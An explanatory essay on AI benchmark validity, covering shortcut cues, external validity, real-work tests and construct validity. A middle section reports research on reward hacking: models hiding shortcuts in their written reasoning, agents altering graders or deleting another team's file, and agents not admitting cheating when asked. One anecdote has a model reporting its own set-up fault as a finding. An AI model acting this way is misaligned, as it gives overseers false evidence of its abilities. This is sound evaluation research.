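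The 93 to 98% figures also call for some caution. The volunteers' labels matched the intended ones on 85.6% of the generated items, and dropping the rest probably removed many of the hardest. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and no volunteer was a native English speaker. The classifier is simple and learned its cues from MNLI, so it would miss any new cues in the hypotheses that the two models wrote. A classifier trained on those hypotheses might find some, although 148 items is a small training set.

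A model may also answer without the evidence because it already knows the subject, as Poliak and colleagues recognised. BioASQ contains yes/no questions about biomedicine, with passages that support the answers. On 1,519 of these questions, the models tested kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed. Performance here means how reliably a model's scores ranked questions with the answer "yes" above those with the answer "no". A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so simple cues in the wording can't explain the result. The models most likely knew the biology, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read a research passage.

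### Simple word features in other benchmarks

NLI datasets are unusually well studied, and other benchmarks might have fewer cues. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) checked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including causation, morality, metaphor and law. For each benchmark, the researchers trained simple classifiers that used features such as single words and word pairs and could not reason about the questions.

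The classifiers scored above 0.2 on Cohen's kappa on nine of the 19 benchmarks. Guessing scores 0, and on a test with two equally common answers, 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy. On two of the benchmarks, one about spatial relations and one about whether a bill matters to a company, kappa was above 0.6, which would correspond to more than 80% accuracy. These benchmarks weren't generally easier for language models than the others, so easiness doesn't seem to explain the classifiers' scores.

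To see whether language models used such features, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected results from 44 models in eleven families. They compared each family's accuracy on items the classifiers got right with its accuracy on items they got wrong. The models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the items the classifiers got right. After a correction for testing eleven families, the *p*-values for these four were between 0.06 and 0.09, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Several other families had only two models tested on five benchmarks, too few to detect a small effect.

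The researchers call this inconclusive, both because of the *p*-values and because the predictable items may be easier for a model that has the intended ability. They ask for experiments that change the items, as Niven and Kao did. Clarke and colleagues later ran such an experiment by making deletions in CLADDER, one of the researchers' 19 benchmarks. The new NLI items address the objection more directly, because researchers wrote them with and without cues and then deleted the cue words.

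### Reasoning models and planted hints

Grok's results raise the possibility that models take fewer shortcuts when they reason before answering. But training can also teach a reasoning model to take a shortcut and then write a plausible-looking argument. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, deliberately produced this behaviour in three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

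They planted a shortcut in three ways:

- They put a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was such and such.
- They numbered each mathematics problem with its own answer, so that a problem whose answer was 42 became question 42. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards correct final answers.
- They left the problems alone but trained the model with a faulty grader, which also accepted any number divisible by 5.

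For the first two, they counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the faulty grader, they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed that grader but failed a correct one. This definition tests the cause directly, since only the hint or the fault changes. But it will mislabel some answers, because a model that solves a hard problem only some of the time may fail the second attempt by chance.

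The models trained on numbered problems earned higher rewards than models trained normally, but they failed when the number was missing or misleading. As with the email signature, someone who watched only the rewards would have thought the training was working.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of a shortcut inside the model. After each step of its written reasoning, they forced it to begin its answer and measured how concentrated its probabilities for the next word were:

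*C* = Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*)

The sum covers every word or word fragment *i* that the model could produce. *C* is 0 if the model is certain and −1.39 if it is divided equally among four possibilities. When a model took a shortcut, *C* tended to be high from the first steps, as if the answer were already settled. The model's confidence grew more gradually when it worked the problem out.

For Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models, this measure ranked a shortcut above a genuine solution 87% of the time on the numbered mathematics problems. On programming problems with the professor's hint, it did so only 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Early confidence can also mean that a problem is easy. The mathematics problems were hard, so the measure might raise more false alarms on an ordinary benchmark.

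A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the written reasoning for shortcuts. Its F1 score was 62 on the numbered mathematics problems, compared with 90 for the confidence-based method. On the equivalent programming problems, the scores were 38 and 75.

A convincing chain of reasoning isn't proof of how a model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written thoughts made it mention shortcuts less, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

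These experiments show that reasoning models can learn shortcuts and hide them, but they don't measure how often a leading model does so on a benchmark that nobody has tampered with.

### Agents that satisfy the grader

In many current tests, a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can take shortcuts that a classifier can't, such as looking up the solution, altering the program that grades it, or meeting the task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking.

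Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent had to free up space in a store of files shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for eight of the 20 models were:

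| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small gaps between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so whether current models cheat depends on the model. Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs here, though it was the only model that kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI without nouns. A model's resistance to one kind of shortcut is evidently a poor predictor of its behaviour with another.

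How often models cheat also depends on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, though some may have taken the instruction literally. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

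Counting cheats is difficult because both human inspectors and automated judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants loopholes in command-line tasks, much as Zhang and colleagues planted hints, so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This count is reliable for the planted loopholes but leaves out any others that an agent finds. Agents also can't be relied on to report their own cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

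Cheating can substantially raise a benchmark score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of the skill under test. The lower figure probably understates what the models could do, since an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to find it honestly. A cheated pass also doesn't suggest the same weakness as a classifier's reaction to the word "never", because an agent often has to work out what the grader checks and how to get round it. This can take considerable skill, though not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

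## External validity, or whether a score carries over to other data and to real work

A score measures performance only on the items in the test, even if an agent passes honestly or a classifier passes every control for shortcuts. People nearly always want to know about other items, and how far they can trust the score depends on how much those items differ from the ones tested.

### Three distances

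A program trained on SQuAD answers questions by picking out a stretch of a Wikipedia article. The narrowest form of external validity is whether its score carries over to new questions by similar writers about other Wikipedia articles. A standard error shows how precisely the score estimates performance on such questions, provided that the test items are a fair sample and have not leaked into the training data.

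Another dataset for the same task can differ from SQuAD in several ways at once. Questions about newspaper articles also test reading, but the vocabulary, the subjects and the habits of the question writers are all different. An error bar calculated from SQuAD alone doesn't cover these differences, because one dataset can't show how much scores vary between datasets.

Real work differs from the benchmark even more than other test data does, because the standard of success changes along with the texts. If an insurance company uses the program to answer customers' questions about their policies, some customers will ask about things their policy doesn't mention, and any customer may act on the reply. A wrong answer about a claim does far more harm than one about opening hours, but an accuracy score counts each as one error.

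In *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) collect examples of programs failing on data moderately different from their training data. Programs trained on SQuAD did poorly on questions about Reddit posts and New York Times articles, and summarisation programs trained on two older datasets did poorly on newer texts about COVID-19.

Results can also hold on new data. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that models know a lot about because it is nearly ten years old. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs. It won 35% in the sequel, which came out in 2026 and is less familiar to models. The sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, since the best human players win about 95% of runs, compared with 85% in the original. But Astra also did better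 relative to those players, so its skill at the first game can't have been only memory of that game.

### From a benchmark to a task

In their 2021 review, Liao and colleagues describe the reasoning behind a typical machine learning paper. Researchers train a model with a new algorithm and find that it beats earlier models on a benchmark. They then assume that the improvement will also appear in applications. Many popular benchmarks make this assumption especially hard to check, because their makers built them only to compare algorithms, with no particular application in mind.

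The distance from a benchmark to a task depends on how broadly people describe the task. A SQuAD score can serve as evidence about picking answers out of Wikipedia, answering questions in English, reading comprehension, or understanding language. Each description includes more texts and kinds of question than the one before, so SQuAD covers less of it. The 2022 paper points out that the task researchers care about is usually at least one or two such steps away from the dataset they used.

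Metrics can measure quality poorly even when the texts are suitable. Liao and colleagues cite several studies in which neither BLEU, a metric for translations, nor ROUGE, a metric for summaries, agreed closely with expert judgements. BLEU has also sometimes ranked systems in a different order from human judges. A developer who tries to raise a system's BLEU score may therefore make its translations worse.

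Liao and colleagues advise people who build benchmarks to look for spurious correlations, to try simple programs on the test, and to run the leading systems on existing datasets as well as the new one. Too few benchmarks come with that last comparison. Of four major datasets for finding text in photographs, only one did. They advise people who build models to test on several varied datasets and to claim no more than those tests support. Because researchers gain from making strong claims, they want reviewers to enforce this advice.

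Nobody yet knows how to choose the varied datasets, though. Researchers have a rough sense that news articles are more like social media posts than like medical journals, but statistical measures of difference don't necessarily capture that. The paper leaves open what makes one dataset represent a task better than another.

### "Out of distribution" as an explanation

When a model does badly on new data, the usual explanation is that the data were out of distribution. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* argues that this is often not good enough. The argument runs as follows:

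1. In statistics, a distribution describes how often each value of a variable occurs. Researchers have not agreed which variables matter for text, so they have no formal definition of an out-of-distribution text and no agreed way to detect one.
2. Without a definition, almost any text can be given the label, and nobody can show that the label is wrong.
3. A model's performance depends on what it has learned as well as on the test data. A fault inside the experiment, such as a spurious correlation in the training set, can therefore cause a failure on new data.
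4. So anyone who blames the distribution should first say which population of texts the model was meant for, and check that a spurious correlation did not produce the original high score.

The first step needs a qualification, because researchers can always choose a variable and measure it. But a measured difference isn't necessarily the cause of a failure. Søgaard and colleagues measured the difference between Wall Street Journal and Xinhua sentences by training a simple program to tell them apart, and the program could distinguish two sections of the Journal nearly as well.

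The BioBERT study supports the third step. The abstracts on which BioBERT failed came from PubMed, like the abstracts it was trained on. Elangovan and colleagues also mention earlier research in which models tended to be less confident about out-of-distribution items. BioBERT was highly confident about the findings that experts checked, though most of them were wrong. Its confidence is only weak evidence that the abstracts were in distribution, because the researchers had selected findings with high confidence and would have got a confident sample from almost any source.

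A fault in the model and a change in the data can also jointly cause a failure. The rule that relied on company A's email signature fails at a third company because the model learned the wrong thing and because the new emails have no signature. Those emails are out of distribution, but knowing that doesn't help the developer decide what to fix. Elangovan and colleagues conclude only that the out-of-distribution explanation is not always sufficient, and their argument establishes that.

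### Telling an internal failure from an external one

The way to find out is to go back to the original data. Take two invented programs, P and Q, that judge whether a review is favourable. Both score 90% on film reviews and 70% on phone reviews, so a developer who has only those scores can't tell them apart. Two further tests can:

| Test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90% | 90% |
| Film reviews without ratings such as "9/10" | 62% | 89% |
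| Phone reviews | 70% | 70% |
| Phone reviews with slang replaced by plain words | 71% | 87% |

P has an internal failure, because it relied on the ratings and so had never judged sentiment well, even in film reviews. The phone reviews only exposed this. Q works without the ratings, and it recovers most of its accuracy when someone replaces "laggy" with "slow". Its failure is external, and it has the same problem as the program that had never learned "heartwarming".

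The two models therefore need different remedies. P needs film reviews in which the rating no longer reveals the verdict, while Q needs phone reviews to learn from, unless its developer stops claiming that it works on phones. Training P on phone reviews might also raise its score, but it could do so by teaching P another cue, such as the phrase "sent it back".

The developer should also have people relabel the phone reviews. If careful readers agree with the official labels only 75% of the time, a score of 70% is weak evidence against either program. Q may still rely on a cue that nobody has thought to remove.

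### When rankings carry over and scores do not

Model rankings may carry over to other data better than scores do. A model that scores 90% on one dataset may not score 90% on another, but the best model on the first may still be the best on the second. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the fullest case for this. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

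In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt explains that machine learning researchers made the mistake of ignoring statistical theory. Statisticians say to lock the test set away, but these researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. The field still made progress, which Hardt attributes to the rankings of models holding up even though their accuracies did not. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as on the much larger ImageNet.

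In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this by building a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They filled it with noisy images from the web and trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, whether the researchers trained them from scratch or fine-tuned them. Each design's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly between the two datasets.

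This result is impressive, but it concerns only how well the designs learn, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the new images. They did not test a network trained on ImageNet on other data without further training, the way people tested the SQuAD programs on Reddit. Liao and colleagues (2022) use the term "algorithm transfer" for when a method keeps its relative advantage on new datasets. They expect methods that exploit a spurious correlation to transfer badly.

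People mostly use language models as released, without retraining, and rankings of released models are much less stable. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that the ranking on one benchmark poorly predicted the ranking on another. When the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning on each benchmark's training data before testing it, the rankings agreed well across all the benchmarks.

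The likely reason is that developers prepare their models for different tests to different degrees. The Max Planck Institute essay compares this to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who didn't. Fine-tuning all the models before the test gives them equal preparation. But this measures a model's potential, while a company that uses the model as released gets only the preparation the developer gave it. Outsiders also can't use this method when a developer doesn't allow fine-tuning.

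Another difficulty is that when models are ranked by their average place across many tasks, adding weaker models can change which one leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's places are 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67. Now two weaker models join. B beats both of them on every task, and A beats them on the first two tasks but not on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores affect the ranking most.

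How models rank also depends on the subject. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

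Even a stable ranking can't show that a model is good enough for a job. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks often argue about different claims. Defenders point out that scores have guided a decade of progress, while critics point out that the same scores don't certify a model as ready for use. Both can be right, because knowing which of two models is better is enough to guide development, but certifying a model requires knowing its absolute level of performance. Hardt's own evidence is that levels don't carry over.

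### Testing models on real work

The most direct way to find out whether models can do a job is to give them the job, as Epoch AI did with its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and the agents of the time failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the exercise in October to six newer models and 11 tasks, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

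The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of them on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake would have had to redo the work, even if the rest of it was done well.

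A follow-up in November gave stronger evidence that benchmark scores may not carry over to real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 on the index, by 169 to 166 according to Mantell and Stewart, but the two had tied at work.

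With only 11 tasks, the 17-point lead is a rough estimate. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average gap is 30/√11, or about 9 points, and a 17-point lead narrowly misses statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be significant. Hong and colleagues had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it lowers the average, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

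The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total.

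When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

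On 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the rise is certainly not due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project in steps. The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects improvements in both the models and the scaffolding. This makes it hard to credit the improvement to the models alone, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what agents can now do. The smaller gaps between models are also uncertain, since Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is about five projects.

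FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, brings a similar standard to programming. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the code, whereas SWE-bench Verified relied on hidden tests. A maintainer may refuse a change that passes every test, for instance because it copies a hundred lines that the project already has elsewhere. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's November comparison.

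In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's October results fit this, as the leading models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into one chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

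Human judges grade the Remote Labor Index, and much of it is design work, yet its top score rose by nearly 39 points in about a year. Performance on open-ended work is evidently improving fast too. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks could still be growing if performance on verifiable tasks is improving faster, but there is no common scale for comparing them. A benchmark where models already score 95% has almost no room left to rise, however much the underlying ability improves.

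### What realism costs

Tests like these resemble real use more closely, but they give up some of the control that made earlier experiments informative. When BERT answered that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", McCoy and colleagues had a good idea of what had gone wrong, because they had written the second sentence entirely in words from the first. A bad research report, by contrast, could come from misreading the instructions, choosing a poor method, mishandling a tool or misjudging the results. Epoch's graders found Astra's mistake with the output limit by examining the work, and the score alone would not have revealed it. Testing whether Astra generally mistakes faults in its set-up for findings would require matched experiments that differ only in whether the set-up is faulty.

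Realistic tests also take more work. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs takes more than most benchmarks, and the Remote Labor Index needs a professional's finished project and a human judgement for every item. Automated judges would take less effort, but Epoch found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias by using a small number of human grades, but Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed.

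These tests are also harder to repeat than a benchmark with fixed answers, which gives another team the same items and scoring rule. Two designers may disagree about whether a chart is cluttered, and an agent with access to the web may find different pages next month. Publishing the tasks would let others check the grading, but the tasks could then leak into training data. Epoch AI accepts that its method is subjective and defends it by noting that AI safety researchers already rely on subjective ratings of risk. The defence is reasonable as long as graders explain their scores and readers treat them as expert opinions.

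Even realistic tasks represent only some kinds of work. Epoch's tasks represent Epoch's work, and the researchers concluded only that models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch". Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although they judged Astra bad at software engineering. Epoch had found Fable well ahead of Astra. Both results may be correct for the work each group sampled, so an employer in some other field would do best to try both models on a few dozen of its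 own tasks.

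## Construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it names

An employer that tests models on its own tasks can still misdescribe what those tasks measure. Suppose a bank asks models to find the names, dates and sums of money in its contracts, and calls the test "contract comprehension". The best model gets 95% right by reading the contracts, without other cues, and does equally well on another bank's contracts. The result is therefore internally and externally valid. But the test doesn't cover who has to pay if a delivery is late, so a lawyer who relies on the test's name will trust the model with questions that nobody has tested it on.

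Psychologists had the same problem with tests of empathy. In many studies, a judge briefly observed a stranger and then predicted the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. The researchers used the accuracy of these predictions to measure empathy. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) cites a mathematical analysis showing that the scores also depended on how the judge saw people in general. A judge who knew how most people answer could presumably score well without noticing anything about the stranger.

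Empathy is a construct, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. Anxious students, for example, should sweat more when they hear they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tense. If scores on a new test rise with both, the test may well measure anxiety. If the scores are also unrelated to the students' social class and career aims, the test is less likely to be measuring academic ambition instead.

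### Agreement between tests

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different abilities. Because every score reflects the method of testing as well as the ability, a researcher needs at least two abilities and two methods to separate their effects. This invented table gives the correlations between four tests that the same pupils took, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

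| | Reading, multiple choice | Reading, written answers | Arithmetic, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, written answers | 0.70 | | |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Arithmetic, written answers | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The two reading tests correlate well (0.70), and so do the two arithmetic tests (0.75). Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.35 or 0.40, and tests that share neither subject nor format correlate at 0.20. The format affects the scores, but the subject matters more, so it is reasonable to name the tests after their subjects. If the two reading tests correlated at only 0.30, the multiple-choice reading test would correlate better with the multiple-choice arithmetic test than with the other reading test, and it might mostly measure skill at multiple choice.

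Campbell and Fiske found that real data often look like that. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a test of "social intelligence", the parts on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated at least as strongly with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness (0.31, 0.48 and 0.47), so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

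Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then creativity's share is tentatively between 0.60², or 36%, and 84%.

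### Whether a benchmark can stand for language understanding

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper compares GLUE and similar benchmarks to this museum:

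1. A dataset has a limited number of items, which particular people chose from particular sources.
2. General language understanding extends to every situation in which people use language.
3. A score on the dataset therefore can't represent general language understanding.
4. Adding more tasks doesn't help, just as adding rooms wouldn't make the museum complete.

A test's limited size is no objection in itself, because a test can sample an ability without covering all of it. If someone knows 70 of 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary, we can estimate that they know 70% of the dictionary, give or take 9 points. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validity, which requires testers to define a universe of items and sample from it systematically.

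But the reply works only if there is something like a dictionary to sample from, and GLUE had none. Its makers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The final tasks are all in English and leave out pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means. They also mix knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world, which is much more open-ended. So the objection to how the tasks were chosen still holds, even though the argument from finite size fails.

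The paper recommends using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as systematic test suites and error analysis. When there is no agreement on the full set of items a test should draw from, Cronbach and Meehl propose construct validation, which means collecting indirect evidence about what the scores reflect.

### What the makers of benchmarks report

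Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark makers provide evidence that their tests measure the abilities they name. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" and found 2,189 matches. A language model narrowed these to 522, then 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each one, the experts answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims.

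| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

Of the definitions the benchmarks gave, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a target with a widely accepted definition. Cronbach and Meehl explain why this matters with the example of aggressiveness. If one psychologist uses the word for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't.

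The figure for random sampling, however, makes practice look worse than it was, because another sound method is to define the range of tasks and deliberately pick items from across it. 55.2% of the benchmarks did this at least in part. More worryingly, 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data were easy to get, and a further 27.0% did so partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so the questions don't test how a model performs with larger ones.

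They also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but they want more clarity from anyone who uses it to test logical reasoning. GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the score doesn't separate the two.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. It recorded what the papers reported, which doesn't establish whether their benchmarks work.

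### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether benchmarks with similar names agree. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias", based mainly on its makers' description. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the top models' scores were too close together and four because the scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. In one of the second four, the instructions called for a single word, but 52 of the questions needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

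For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares how two tests rank the same models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

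Scores on benchmarks of the same capability usually agreed, which is convergent evidence of validity. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as they did with one another, so discriminant evidence was missing. Summarisation was the only one of the four capabilities that the scores distinguished from the others.

Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers. They used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

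P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested how well each version predicted held-out answers, using AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, the mixed pairs should have gained more.

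Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept can have several independent parts. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs that need not be correlated.

Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because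 companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

The study provides less evidence about language understanding. Only three benchmarks had the label "comprehension", and one of them, BoolQ, was among the eight that were dropped. That left a single pair, a test of answering questions about stories and a test of sorting texts into categories.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

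Reasoning and knowledge scores could rise together even if they measured different things. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for such a general factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate model size from ability, using scores from 4,395 public models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The usual method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus an error:

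score on task *i* = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ

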